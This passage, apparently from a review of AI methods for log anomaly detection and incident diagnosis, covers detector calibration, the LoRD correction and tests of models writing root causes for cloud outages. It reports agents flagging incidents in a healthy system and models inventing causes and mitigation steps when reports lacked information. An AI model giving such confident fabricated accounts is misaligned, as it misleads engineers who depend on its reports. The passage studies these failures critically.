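The large share of rare operations is to be expected, because a detector trained only on normal logs can recognise an unfamiliar entry but cannot tell whether it records a fault or a repair. Longer sequences are more likely to be wrongly flagged, since one unfamiliar entry is enough to flag the whole sequence. The HDFS sequences average 30 entries, so if each normal entry had a 0.1% chance of looking unfamiliar, the detector would flag about 3% of normal sequences.

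EnrichLog probably has the same weakness. It retrieves the nearest past entries, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that these may be irrelevant for a completely new kind of message. To save money when they compared parsers, they also had GPT-5 mini explain only templates that occurred more than ten times, which leaves out the rare operations that caused most of LogNEO's false alarms. An engineer would deal with such an alert by checking whether somebody was running a recovery at the time, but the log may not contain that information.

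Eje and colleagues also inspected 50 missed anomalies. They attributed 71% of them to abnormal values inside ordinary messages, such as a wrong block count. (The percentage must be approximate, since 71% of 50 is 35.5.) LogNEO could not have caught these because the parser removes the values before the model receives the sequence.

### Parsing errors

Language models can also parse logs, but they sometimes misread a line. *LLMLog* (Teng, Li and Chen, 2025) gives the example "rts: kernel terminated for reason 1004". The correct template keeps all the words and replaces 1004 with a placeholder for a code. According to the paper, a model may instead drop the end of the line and return only "rts: kernel terminated", or it may leave 1004 in place despite instructions in the prompt to replace it.

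These mistakes would affect a later diagnosis differently. If the end of the line is missing, terminations for different reasons look the same, so a serious one could pass as routine or a routine one could raise an alarm. If the number is left in, every code gets its own template, and a detector that treats new templates as suspicious would raise an alarm the first time the kernel terminated for another reason, even a harmless one.

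LLMLog includes a check for such errors. The model must copy the original words next to its labels, and a program compares them with the input. A missing or added word shows that the model has misread the line. The system combines this check with the probability the model assigned to its answer, and sends the most doubtful lines to a person, along with lines that resemble many others. The word comparison matters because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong template (see the next section).

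People labelled at most 200 lines for each of 16 data sets, and GPT-4o used those lines as examples for parsing the rest. It got every template right on 11 data sets and at least 96% of lines right on the other five. On BGL, it parsed 99.9% of lines correctly, compared with 44% for Drain, the conventional parser that both EnrichLog and LogNEO use. Eje and colleagues had estimated Drain's accuracy on BGL at about 91%, so the two teams presumably defined correctness differently.

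Even a parser that scores 99.9% can fail on the rare events that matter most for diagnosis because, as Ma and colleagues point out, common messages dominate an average taken over lines. Many parsers also store their templates for reuse to save time, so one wrong template can affect every later line that matches it.

### Login behaviour described in prose

A more recent study found few false alarms with one of the same models. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) set up a small network, generated normal and suspicious logins on a Linux computer, and condensed hundreds of log events into 75 scenarios, of which they labeled 51 anomalous and 24 normal. Llama 3.1 8B caught 45 of the 51 anomalies and wrongly flagged only 2 of the 24 normal scenarios. In Peng and colleagues' test, the same model without added knowledge had flagged 27% of the normal BGL entries.

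The models in this study received plain-English descriptions rather than raw logs. One example was "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP" (SSH is a common method of remote login). Whoever wrote that sentence had already picked out the relevant events and put them in order, which is a large part of the diagnosis. The prompt also defined the severity levels and listed seven signs of suspicious behaviour, including logins from places too far apart and retries at perfectly regular intervals. These instructions are a form of added knowledge, and Henshaw and Karmakar did not test the models without the seven signs. A small model can judge an event reasonably well once someone has told it what to look for, which fits fairly well with EnrichLog's result.

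The sample is too small to show how often the model would raise false alarms in practice. Two errors in 24 is a rate of 8.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 27%. If one case in a thousand were anomalous, precision would be between roughly 8% and 0.3% across that range. The mix of scenarios was also unusual, since 68% were anomalous, and some labels depended on a fine distinction between "slightly unusual" behaviour, which counted as normal, and "suspicious" behaviour, which did not.

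Wazuh, a security tool that applies fixed rules, caught 16 of the 51 anomalies, and OpenSearch, a statistical detector, caught 13. The language model caught more, and with 51 anomalies, differences this large are very unlikely to be chance. But the two tools worked from the log events themselves, without the written descriptions the model had, so some of the model's advantage comes from the people who wrote those descriptions.

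Another model, gpt-oss-20b, returned an answer in the required format for only 22 of the 75 scenarios. It got 21 of those right, but a program that reads the answers automatically would have had no usable answer for the other 53.

### Incidents reported in a healthy system

So far the models have judged records that someone else selected. An agent, a language model that works in several steps and calls tools, chooses which logs and measurements to look at, so it has more chances to find something that looks wrong. Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causely*, using a demonstration web shop with 24 small services. They work for Causely, a company that sells the remedy they were testing, so their results need more caution than the others in this section.

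The researchers compared four set-ups: the coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI, and two versions of HolmesGPT, an agent for investigating incidents, one running on a Claude model and the other on a Gemini model. They asked each set-up three questions while the shop was running normally. Codex and the Claude version of HolmesGPT each wrongly reported incidents 67% of the time, or on two of the three questions. Claude Code and the Gemini version of HolmesGPT reported none.

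The paper describes three of the errors.

- Codex found refused connections in the logs of the checkout service and traced them to a restart of the product catalogue. The restart had happened 74 minutes earlier and was long over.
- HolmesGPT tried to test the connection to the checkout service, but the test failed because a command-line tool was missing from its own working directory. It concluded that the checkout service was not responding, then described the effects on several other services.
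- HolmesGPT also found genuine security certificate errors in the monitoring system and blamed them for problems at the checkout, to which they had no connection.

In the first and third cases, the agent found real log entries but wrongly assumed that they explained a current incident. The missing tool is a different kind of error because the fault was in the agent's own set-up, not in the shop.

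At least one question asked for the root cause of an incident that did not exist. A person might also look for a fault after such a question, though a good engineer would eventually answer that there wasn't one. The agents had difficulty reaching that answer. Claude Code, which made no false reports, averaged nearly six minutes per question on the healthy shop and processed about seven times as much text as when the shop had a real fault. Dalal and colleagues argue that raw monitoring data gives an agent no clear reason to stop searching, which seems right.

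Causely's product keeps a map of the services and their dependencies, and it can explicitly return that no root cause is active. With access to the product, HolmesGPT on Claude made no false reports and Codex made one. Across all four set-ups, the total fell from four wrong answers in twelve to one in twelve. A difference that small could easily be chance. A free script that checks whether every service is responding normally might also have done as well, but the study compared the product only with having no such help.

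## High confidence in wrong log labels

The small models in Peng and colleagues' test were not trained on the logs they judged, and without added knowledge they flagged far too much. An operator with labelled logs can train a detector on them instead. Such detectors are often very accurate, but when they label a real anomaly as normal, their confidence tends to be above 90%. An engineer has little reason to check an entry marked normal with 99% confidence, so the fault may go unnoticed until something breaks.

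*Too Sure to Be Safe* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) measured this problem in five detectors, all tiny by current standards, using logs from the same four supercomputers as Peng and colleagues. One detector was a version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, that Lim, Zhu and Pang adapted to logs in *Adapting Large Language Models for Parameter-Efficient Log Anomaly Detection* (2025). Another, NeuralLog, also builds on a pretrained language model. The other three, TextCNN, LogRobust and LightLog, are conventional neural networks.

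These detectors compute their confidence, whereas the wind turbine models wrote "High" or "Low" beside their labels. For each sequence of log entries, the detector produces a score *z* and converts it into a probability that the sequence is anomalous, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). With a threshold of 0.5, a sequence with *p* = 0.97 gets the label "anomalous" with confidence 0.97, and one with *p* = 0.03 gets the label "normal" with the same confidence.

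### Three measures of confidence

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the labels into bins by confidence, such as 0.90 to 0.95, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its labels that are right. If bin *m* holds *n*ₘ of the *n* labels, with accuracy *a*ₘ and average confidence *c*ₘ, then

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |*a*ₘ − *c*ₘ|.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probability and the truth, where *y* is 1 for a real anomaly and 0 for a normal sequence:

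Brier score = (1 / *n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Li and colleagues added confidence on error (CoE), which is the average confidence of the wrong labels alone. If *E* is the set of wrong labels, |*E*| is their number and *c*ᵢ is the confidence of label *i*, then

CoE = (1 / |*E*|) × Σ *c*ᵢ, summed over the labels in *E*.

Suppose a detector labels 1,000 sequences, gets 990 right and gives every label a confidence of 0.99. All the labels fall into one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.99, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The Brier score is 0.0099. Both scores look excellent, even though the detector gave its ten wrong labels a confidence of 0.99.

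A detector can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without detecting any anomalies. If ten of 1,000 log sequences are anomalous, a program that labels every sequence "normal" with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero but misses all ten.

A high CoE shows that a detector's confidence scores fail to separate wrong labels from right ones. It doesn't prove miscalibration, because the detector in the example has a high CoE and is perfectly calibrated. A detector could also reach the lowest possible CoE, 0.5, by giving every label a confidence of 0.5, but those scores would be useless. Studies should therefore report CoE with the average confidence on correct labels, as Li and colleagues do.

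### What changed the confidence on errors

Li and colleagues varied the detectors and their training to see what would lower CoE.

| Change | Confidence on error | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| History lengthened from 5 to 30 log entries | 0.98 to 0.90 | ECE rose from 0.13 to 0.17 |
| More adjustable weights in fine-tuning | Close to 1 throughout | F1 rose from 0.61 to 0.94 |
| Larger classifier | 0.90 to nearly 0.99 | F1 above 0.999 at every size |
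| Class-weighted loss | 0.996 to 0.718 | ECE and Brier score fell |

A longer history helped a little. The ECE figures in that row are puzzling and may be percentages. Accuracy stayed above 98%, and overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the error rate, which was below 0.02. Most of the 0.13 would therefore have to come from too little confidence in correct labels, which would mean the wrong labels had higher confidence than the correct ones.

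Fine-tuning more weights made the detector much more accurate, but it assigned almost total confidence to the labels it still got wrong.

Larger classifiers might be more overconfident because of how they are trained. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that calibration error grew with the size of an image classifier. Training rewards a network for giving the correct label a high probability. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising its confidence, and the higher confidence carries over to new examples that it gets wrong.

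But the rise from 0.90 to 0.99 could also be partly an effect of averaging. Suppose a small classifier makes ten errors, five with confidence 0.8 and five with confidence 1.0, for a CoE of 0.9. If a larger classifier corrects only the five errors made with confidence 0.8, its CoE rises to 1.0, even though it makes fewer errors and is no more confident in those that remain. With F1 above 0.999, the actual errors were a very small share of the labels. They also may not have been independent. In the standard set-up, each sequence held ten entries and started one entry later than the previous sequence, so a single missed event could count as several errors.

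Class-weighted loss had by far the largest effect. It penalizes mistakes on rare anomalies more heavily during training, which raises the predicted probability of an anomaly in doubtful cases. Resampling the training data, by repeating anomalies or discarding normal sequences, helped only modestly.

These corrections can distort probabilities. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for rare classes, a classifier trained on artificially balanced data overestimates the probability of the rare class in real data. Class weighting may do less harm than resampling. In tests on ensembles of decision trees, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that weighting raised ECE only from 0.052 to 0.058, while discarding much of the common class seriously harmed calibration. Li and colleagues compared these corrections only on anomalous logs, so the 0.718 has no matching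 figure for weighting's effect on normal logs.

### Why missed anomalies get the most confidence

On BGL, the detectors' confidence was often above 0.9 when they labeled an anomaly as normal, but much closer to 0.5 when they labeled a normal sequence as anomalous. For LightLog, NeuralLog and GPT-2, the calibration error was more than ten times higher on anomalous logs than on normal logs.

Part of this gap arises because anomalies are rare. In the example with 1,000 sequences, the program that always answers "normal" has a calibration error of 0.01 on the 990 normal sequences and 0.99 on the ten anomalies, even though its overall ECE is zero. A detector trained on logs that are nearly all normal defaults to "normal" with high confidence when an anomaly contains nothing it has learned to associate with trouble.

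This is also the main difference from the untrained models, which classified each BGL entry by its wording and had no information that 92% of the entries were normal.

Overfitting makes the problem worse. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) analyses linear classifiers, the usual form of a neural network's last layer. With many features and few examples, such a classifier can separate its training data perfectly, but the boundary lies too close to the rare class, so new rare cases often fall on the wrong side. In the paper's simulations, as the rare class shrank towards nothing, its error rate approached 100% while the common class's approached zero. Moving the boundary evened out the two error rates, but calibration still got worse as the imbalance grew.

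Faults also change over time. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the first 70% of the BGL logs and tested them on the rest in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*. Of the anomalous test windows, 55.5% contained at least one log template that had not appeared in the first 70%. A detector based on decision trees and template counts had an F1 of 0.99 when they split the logs at random, and 0.40 when they split them by date. Li and colleagues also split their logs by date, so some of their confident misses may have involved messages that were new to the detector.

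The contrast between missed anomalies and false alarms may not hold on every machine. LogRobust's false alarms on Spirit and Liberty still had average confidences of 0.90 and 0.81 after Li and colleagues applied their correction.

### Corrections after training

The simplest way to correct a trained detector's confidence is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides every score *z* by a single positive number *T*, the temperature, before converting it into a probability. With *T* = 2, the confidence for a score of 4.6 falls from 0.99 to 0.91. The labels stay the same because the division doesn't change the sign of the score. Guo and colleagues chose *T* on a separate set of labelled examples, and for one image classifier this cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

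Temperature scaling does little about confident errors. It adjusts all labels with the same score in the same way, so a wrong label that had more confidence than a right one still has more afterwards. The best *T* also depends mostly on the correct labels, because they far outnumber the wrong ones.

Wang, Gong and Wang (2022), in *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models*, proposed selective scaling, which trains a small classifier to guess which labels are wrong and applies a higher temperature to those. They developed it for models that label every pixel of an image. In Li and colleagues' version for logs, the classifier used the detector's output, such as its confidence. This classifier can't always distinguish confident errors from confident correct labels, because the detector's output can be identical for both.

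Li and colleagues' own method, LoRD (Log Reconstruction and Distance), instead uses the detector's hidden representation, the list of numbers that the network computes for a sequence before producing its answer.

1. The trained detector labels a set of validation logs, for which the correct labels are known. LoRD records each predicted label, its confidence and the hidden representation.
2. LoRD separates the sequences that the detector called normal from those it called anomalous.
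3. For each predicted label, it trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The training data contain only the hidden representations of correctly labelled sequences.
4. For every sequence, it measures the squared distance between the hidden representation and its reconstruction. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar inputs well, so a large distance means that the sequence looks unlike those the detector labelled correctly.
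5. It uses the known errors in the validation logs to set two cut-offs for each predicted label, which divide the distances into low, middle and high. The user chooses what share of errors to catch and what share of labels LoRD may flag. For "normal" labels the priority is to catch missed anomalies, and for "anomalous" labels it is to keep good alarms intact.
6. It raises the confidence of labels with a low distance to 1 or towards it, leaves the middle group alone, and lowers the confidence of those with a high distance to just above 0.5 or towards it.

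For a suspicious "normal" label, confidence is reduced more as the distance past the cut-off grows. The new confidence is (1 − *α*)*p* + 0.5*α*, where *p* is now the original confidence in the label and *α* rises from 0 at the cut-off towards 1. This formula omits a tiny margin that keeps the result above 0.5. With *α* = 0.63, a confidence of 0.98 drops to about 0.68.

Replacing the two autoencoders with a single shared one lowered LogRobust's average confidence in the BGL anomalies it had correctly detected from 0.99 to 0.56. A single autoencoder would therefore have cast doubt on most of the correct alarms.

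### Results and costs

The table shows confidence on missed anomalies in the BGL logs before and after several corrections. Ensembling averages the predictions of several separately trained detectors.

| Detector | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Selective scaling | Ensembling | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| LogRobust | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
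| LightLog | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| NeuralLog | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

LoRD had the lowest figure for all five detectors on all four machines, between 0.50 and 0.70. Logistic scaling and beta scaling, which also adjust the output probabilities, did about as badly on BGL as temperature scaling. Temperature scaling raised LightLog's confidence in its wrong labels, which can happen when the best *T* for the correct labels is below 1.

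The comparison somewhat favours LoRD, because LoRD is designed to push suspicious labels towards 0.5 and the table measures how close the errors came to 0.5. Temperature scaling is instead designed to make confidence match accuracy overall. Still, the difference is large enough to show that the hidden representations contained information about errors that the other corrections did not use.

An average can also hide errors that LoRD failed to catch. NeuralLog's missed anomalies on Liberty had an average confidence of 0.68 after correction, which could mean that about a third were still near 1 and the rest near 0.5. LoRD sets the confidence of a "normal" label to exactly 1 when the distance is low, so a missed anomaly that the detector represents much like normal logs ends up with higher confidence than before.

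LoRD never changes a label, so the detector misses exactly as many anomalies as before. LoRD helps only if a person or another program checks the low-confidence "normal" labels, and how much work that takes depends on how many correct labels have also had their confidence lowered.

After correction, LogRobust's average confidence on correctly labelled normal sequences was 0.94 on Spirit and 0.92 on Liberty. If it was close to 1 before, LoRD must have lowered the confidence of at least 12% of these labels on Spirit and 17% on Liberty, because it never lowers a confidence below 0.5. In the earlier example of 100,000 windows with 100 real anomalies, checking 12% of the normal windows would add nearly 12,000 checks to look for the five anomalies the detector missed. An operator could set a stricter limit for flagging labels, but would then catch fewer of the missed anomalies.

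Nearly all the labels in that 12% are right, so a confidence near 0.5 greatly understates their accuracy. This alone would add about 0.06 to the ECE on Spirit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that LoRD may worsen ECE and the Brier score, but call the effect on normal logs acceptable. It seems best to treat LoRD's output as a signal for review, not as the probability that a label is right.

The cut-offs are another weak point because LoRD needs examples of the detector's errors to set them, and an accurate detector makes few. Li and colleagues reserved 5% of each data set for this step. When that portion contained no errors of the required kind, they used another 5% that they had already used to choose the best version of the detector. New kinds of messages could also make the cut-offs out of date, which they leave to future work.

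### Closed commercial models

LoRD needs a model's hidden representations, which a company can read if it runs the model on its own computers. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore, 2026) describes an alternative that also needs this access, because it uses the internal states of a fine-tuned classifier to return a set of plausible labels instead of one. But most commercial models run on the provider's computers, and customers receive only the text of the answer.

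Even temperature scaling needs the scores behind the answer. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) lists OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that do not return token probabilities (the probabilities of the words or word pieces in the answer). According to Anthropic's documentation, its OpenAI-compatible interface for Claude ignores requests for these probabilities and always leaves the field empty.

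A customer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but the numbers are coarse. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B classify movie reviews, it used only eight confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. Getting above 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because no stated value allowed a cutoff in between. Weighting each digit of the stated number by its token probability reduced the share rejected to 28.1%, but this method again requires access to the probabilities.

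Another option is to train a separate model to judge the answers. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained one on the graded answers of seven models, including closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. It reads the question and the answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Pinocchio reached an AUROC of 0.86, where AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing gives 0.5. The models' own stated confidence, after a statistical correction, had a better ECE (0.009 compared with Pinocchio's 0.107) but an AUROC of only 0.64, so choosing between them by ECE would favor the one that was much worse at finding errors.

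The researchers trained and tested Pinocchio on questions in subjects such as mathematics and science, not on log entries. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated for models it had not seen in training. For four such models, the ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30, and about 100 labelled answers from each model brought it below 0.09. An operator using it on logs would need at least that many checked labels, including some missed anomalies, which are the hardest to collect.

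## Invented causes in short cloud incident reports

A model usually has to produce only a label for a maintenance note or log entry, but after a cloud outage, engineers want a sentence or two explaining what went wrong. A language model can write a plausible explanation from almost any description of the symptoms. Researchers tested three models on public incident reports after removing the cause from the text. The remaining text nearly always contained too little information to identify the cause, but the models hardly ever gave that answer. They got the cause right about a quarter of the time.

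### CloudIR-Bench

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) contains 950 incident reports published by five cloud services: 429 from Atlassian, 176 from Google Cloud, 144 from GitHub, 120 from Microsoft Azure and 81 from Google Workspace. Engineers wrote these reports after fixing the problem, so nearly all give the root cause, and most also give the mitigation, the action that ended the disruption. The researchers set those parts aside as the answer key and deleted any other sentence that revealed the answer, so that the rest resembled what an engineer would know at the start of an incident.

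GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, condensed the remaining text into a short summary. Eight models then had to state the root cause and the mitigation from only the title and this summary, without any telemetry. They were GPT-4.1 itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and six freely downloadable models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all well behind the current leaders.

The main scores measure how closely a model's wording matches the engineers' wording, on a scale from 0 to 100. For root causes, no model averaged more than 3.1 on BLEU-4 or 17 on ROUGE-L, which both measure shared words. On BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, every model scored between 77 and 82 for every provider. None of these scores, low or high, measures how many causes were right.

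To find out, the researchers took 25 incidents from each provider and classified the answers of three models by hand.

| Result | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 32 | 33 | 99 |
| Wrong, with false facts | 36 | 22 | 26 | 84 |
| Wrong, with faulty reasoning | 20 | 31 | 22 | 73 |
| Wrong, "Other" | 28 | 37 | 38 | 103 |
| Declined to name a cause | 7 | 3 | 6 | 16 |

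Of the 375 answers, 26.4% were correct, but most of those were vague. Only seven matched the engineers' cause precisely. False facts and faulty reasoning together dominate the errors, as Tran and colleagues write, but "Other" is the largest single group. Like most benchmarks, theirs counts refusals as incorrect, and there were 16 of them.

GPT-5.2 was not among the three models. It had a lower BERTScore than GPT-4.1 for all five providers, but that could reflect different phrasing rather than worse diagnoses.

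### The file-upload incident

On 18 July 2022, Google Cloud and Google Workspace customers could not attach files to their support cases for five and a half hours. According to the summary, the problem affected all users of both services, through the Cloud Console and Admin Console websites, but customers could still create cases.

The real cause was a configuration change in a global load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among servers. The change made the file upload service inaccessible. The model's generated diagnosis was instead a failure of the Admin Console's file uploads, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database".

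Tran and colleagues point out that many root causes have the form "A due to B", where A is the visible effect and B is its cause. Here A is the failed uploads and B is the configuration change. The summary already contains A, so a model can repeat it accurately and still miss B. Crossing out everything in the answer that was already in the summary makes this error easy to spot. Here that leaves only "the backend service, API, or database", which covers most of the software behind any website.

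The model also got part of A wrong by placing the failure in only the Admin Console, although the summary named both consoles. That detail was useful because a fault that hits two websites at once is probably in something they share.

The model's backend explanation is a poor guess rather than an invented cause, because the model wrote "likely". But it stated without qualification that the incident ended when people identified the root cause, implemented a fix, informed users and held a post-mortem. Google had actually disabled attachments and reversed the configuration change. Invented facts like these were more common in mitigations than in causes. The researchers found false facts in 177 of the 278 mitigations they graded as incorrect, probably because a model has to say what particular people did and the summary doesn't mention it.

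### How word-overlap scores reward a wrong cause

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that series has *L* words and the two texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual score is 2*L* / (*m* + *n*), multiplied by 100. BLEU-4 measures the share of the answer's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference. It multiplies the four shares together, takes the fourth root, and penalises answers shorter than the reference.

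Suppose the engineers wrote, "Users could not upload files due to a configuration change in the load balancer." The table shows the scores of two possible answers.

| Answer | Cause | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Users could not upload files due to a full disk in the storage server." | Wrong | 71 | 56 |
| "A bad load balancer setting blocked attachments." | Right | 29 | 0 |

The wrong answer shares ten of its 14 words with the reference, in the same order. Eight of those ten describe the effect or belong to the phrase "due to a". The right answer shares only "a", "load" and "balancer". Its BLEU-4 score is zero because it has no three-word sequence in common with the reference.

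Real reports have the same problem. In a Gmail incident that Tran and colleagues reproduce, 29 of the 53 words in the official root cause repeat the description of customer impact. An answer that copied those 29 words would score about 71 on ROUGE-L, four times the best average in the benchmark, without naming any cause. The models read a condensed version, so they could not have copied the passage exactly, but they could still have earned credit for describing the delayed emails.

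The BLEU figures are also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 scored 1.57 on Azure for its first answer but only 0.55 for the best of its top five, which should be at least as high. The researchers presumably calculated the two figures differently.

Microsoft researchers had found overlap scores unreliable in an earlier study. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models*, trained several models on the company's incidents. One, the small language model RoBERTa, produced only 160 different root causes for 2,621 incidents. Generic sentences such as "There is a bug in the code" fit many reports, and RoBERTa scored 4.21 on BLEU-4, an overlap score, close to the best model's 4.24. Davinci, a version of GPT-3, scored lowest, at 3.34.

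The engineers who handled the incidents disagreed with that ranking. They rated Davinci's causes highest for correctness, at 2.88 out of 5, and RoBERTa's lowest, at 1.56. The comparison favoured Davinci somewhat, because the engineers rated the best of its five suggestions, while RoBERTa offered only one. Across models and measures, the correlation between overlap scores and the engineers' ratings ranged from −0.42 to +0.62.

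### Grading by another model

An LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, can recognise the same cause when it is worded differently. Tran and colleagues chose not to use one. They argue that models favour their own answers, lack the necessary knowledge of the systems and give different scores from one run to the next.

*Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models* (Herrmann, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) used a judge on support tickets for industrial robots. The old tickets generally did not state a root cause, so GPT-4 extracted one from the experts' discussion and the final resolution. Other models then tried to find the cause from the problem description and log files alone. The judge rated from 1 to 10 how similar each model's cause was to the one GPT-4 had extracted, not whether the diagnosis was right.

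Ten experts checked a sample and produced 53 sets of ratings. On individual tickets, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was only 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On tickets where the expert accepted GPT-4's reference cause, it rose to 0.34. The correlation between experts was 0.32, so on those tickets the judge agreed with an expert about as well as a second expert did. But the experts accepted the reference as right or possibly right only 49% of the time. In some of the other cases, they gave a high rating to a cause that a model had found in the log files and that the reference had missed. A judge that compares answers with the reference would lower the score of such a diagnosis because it differs from the reference.

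Judges are much more capable now, but the experts still disagree. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) studied 12 incidents with Volvo's driverless haulage trucks. A multi-agent system used the truck's recordings and source code to propose three causes for each incident. Two engineers and two LLM judges, all given the actual fix for comparison, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Any answer that "restates the symptom as its own cause" gets a 2, which directly addresses the "A due to B" error.

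One engineer accepted at least one proposed cause in nine of the incidents, and the other in four. Of the judges, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted at least one in nine incidents and GPT-5.6 Terra in five. Claude gave the same score as the more lenient engineer for 28% of the proposals, but both accepted at least one cause in the same nine incidents. The two engineers gave the same score for 31% of the proposals. Claude also wrote the proposals, so some of its leniency may be bias toward its own output.

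*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) reports better agreement between LLM judges and people. On 24 explanations of software failures, the judges largely agreed with 12 participants about the criteria for causes and useful actions, though less about brevity. Separate, specific criteria may be easier to apply than a single correctness score. For incident reports, it would make sense for the judge to grade the effect and the cause separately and count only the cause.

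### How much of the error comes from the reports

The models in CloudIR-Bench could only infer the cause from symptoms, and different faults often produce the same symptoms. People also find it hard to infer causes from limited incident details. Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, wanted to give a model worked examples that reasoned from a Microsoft incident's title and description to its known cause. They found such examples "extremely challenging" to write even when they knew the cause, and ran their tests without any.

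Models do much better when the answer is in the text. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026), six models extracted facts such as the affected service and the start time from complete reports. The best average accuracy was 95% for Amazon, 81% for Azure and 77% for Google Cloud. Choosing the right category of root cause was harder, with a best result of 74% on Azure, whose reports do explain the cause.

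So the missing information probably explains most of the failures to find the cause, but not why the models named one anyway. Roy and colleagues' results suggest that they didn't have to. They tested GPT-4 in three set-ups, none of which could query the affected systems. In the first, the prompt contained ten similar past incidents. The second added an instruction to think step by step. The third was an agent that alternated between reasoning and searching either past incidents or the full description of the current one. The researchers classified 97 answers from each set-up.

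| Set-up | Right cause | Wrong cause | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past incidents only | 38 | 48 | 11 | −10 |
| Past incidents, step by step | 38 | 40 | 19 | −2 |
| Agent | 34 | 24 | 39 | +10 |

The agent ranked last under the usual grading, which counts only right answers, but it ranks first if each wrong cause loses a point, a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues' argument supports. The share of answers with invented facts was 40% with past incidents only, 12% with step-by-step thinking and 4% with the agent.

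The agent declined 40% of the time, compared with 4% for the models in CloudIR-Bench. Different instructions may explain some of that gap. Greater ability doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious, though. According to *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), Joren and colleagues found that large models tend to answer instead of abstaining when the text they have is insufficient.

The hand classification roughly separates errors that may come from sparse reports from errors the model introduced. Tran and colleagues adapted their categories from Roy and colleagues, who used "Other" for answers, often plausible, that were wrong without an identifiable mistake. Roy and colleagues attribute many of these to sparse reports. If Tran's team used the category the same way, 103 of the 260 wrong causes (40%) were guesses of this kind, and the other 157 (60%) contained a false fact or a reasoning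 error that the model had introduced. The next section covers reasoning errors further.

The models may also have recalled some of the correct answers from training instead of diagnosing the incidents, since the reports were public. Tran and colleagues think the low scores make this unlikely for most answers, but they can't rule it out.

### Past incidents, suspected causes and live data

Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the five most similar past reports with their causes, but this helped only a little. Its BERTScore rose from 81.7 to 82.4 on Azure, from 79.8 to 80.9 on GitHub and hardly at all on Google Cloud, while its BLEU-4 fell to zero on GitHub and Google Cloud. The scores with past reports in the prompt cover only 30% of the incidents, so even these small changes are uncertain. The researchers did not classify the new answers by hand, so it is unclear whether more of the causes were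 right.

Roy and colleagues also added engineers' discussions of past incidents, which made no clear difference. In many of the comments, engineers report the result of a check, such as a database query, that the model could not repeat for the new incident. Retrieval worked far better for the supercomputer logs in Peng and colleagues' study, probably because nearly identical log lines should usually get the same label, while even nearly identical outages can have different causes.

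A reporter's own theory in a ticket can mislead a model. In one of the Volvo incidents, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp after briefly exceeding its speed limit, and the reporter blamed the speed control. All three causes proposed by a single agent followed that theory. The actual cause was that the excess speed had switched off the search for ground the truck must not drive on. The multi-agent system found this because most of its agents read a description that kept the observation about speed but left out the theory, which a separate agent was given to test. In another incident, only that separate agent found the right cause, so deleting such theories altogether would be a mistake.

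Some questions about an incident can be settled only with live data. Roy and colleagues describe an automatic alert, with an empty description, about a setting that no longer matched the central server. If no customers were using the affected cluster of machines, the alert was a false alarm. Otherwise, an engineer had to repair the setting. Only a database query could show which was the case. When the researchers gave their agent the query tool and the team's written procedure, it consistently recognised the false alarms. It was less reliable when customers were affected, because it often failed to filter the query results correctly. Without the tool, a model would sometimes have guessed right, but an engineer would still have had to run the query to check.

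### What a well-supported answer would look like

For the file-upload incident, a good answer from the summary alone might have read as follows:

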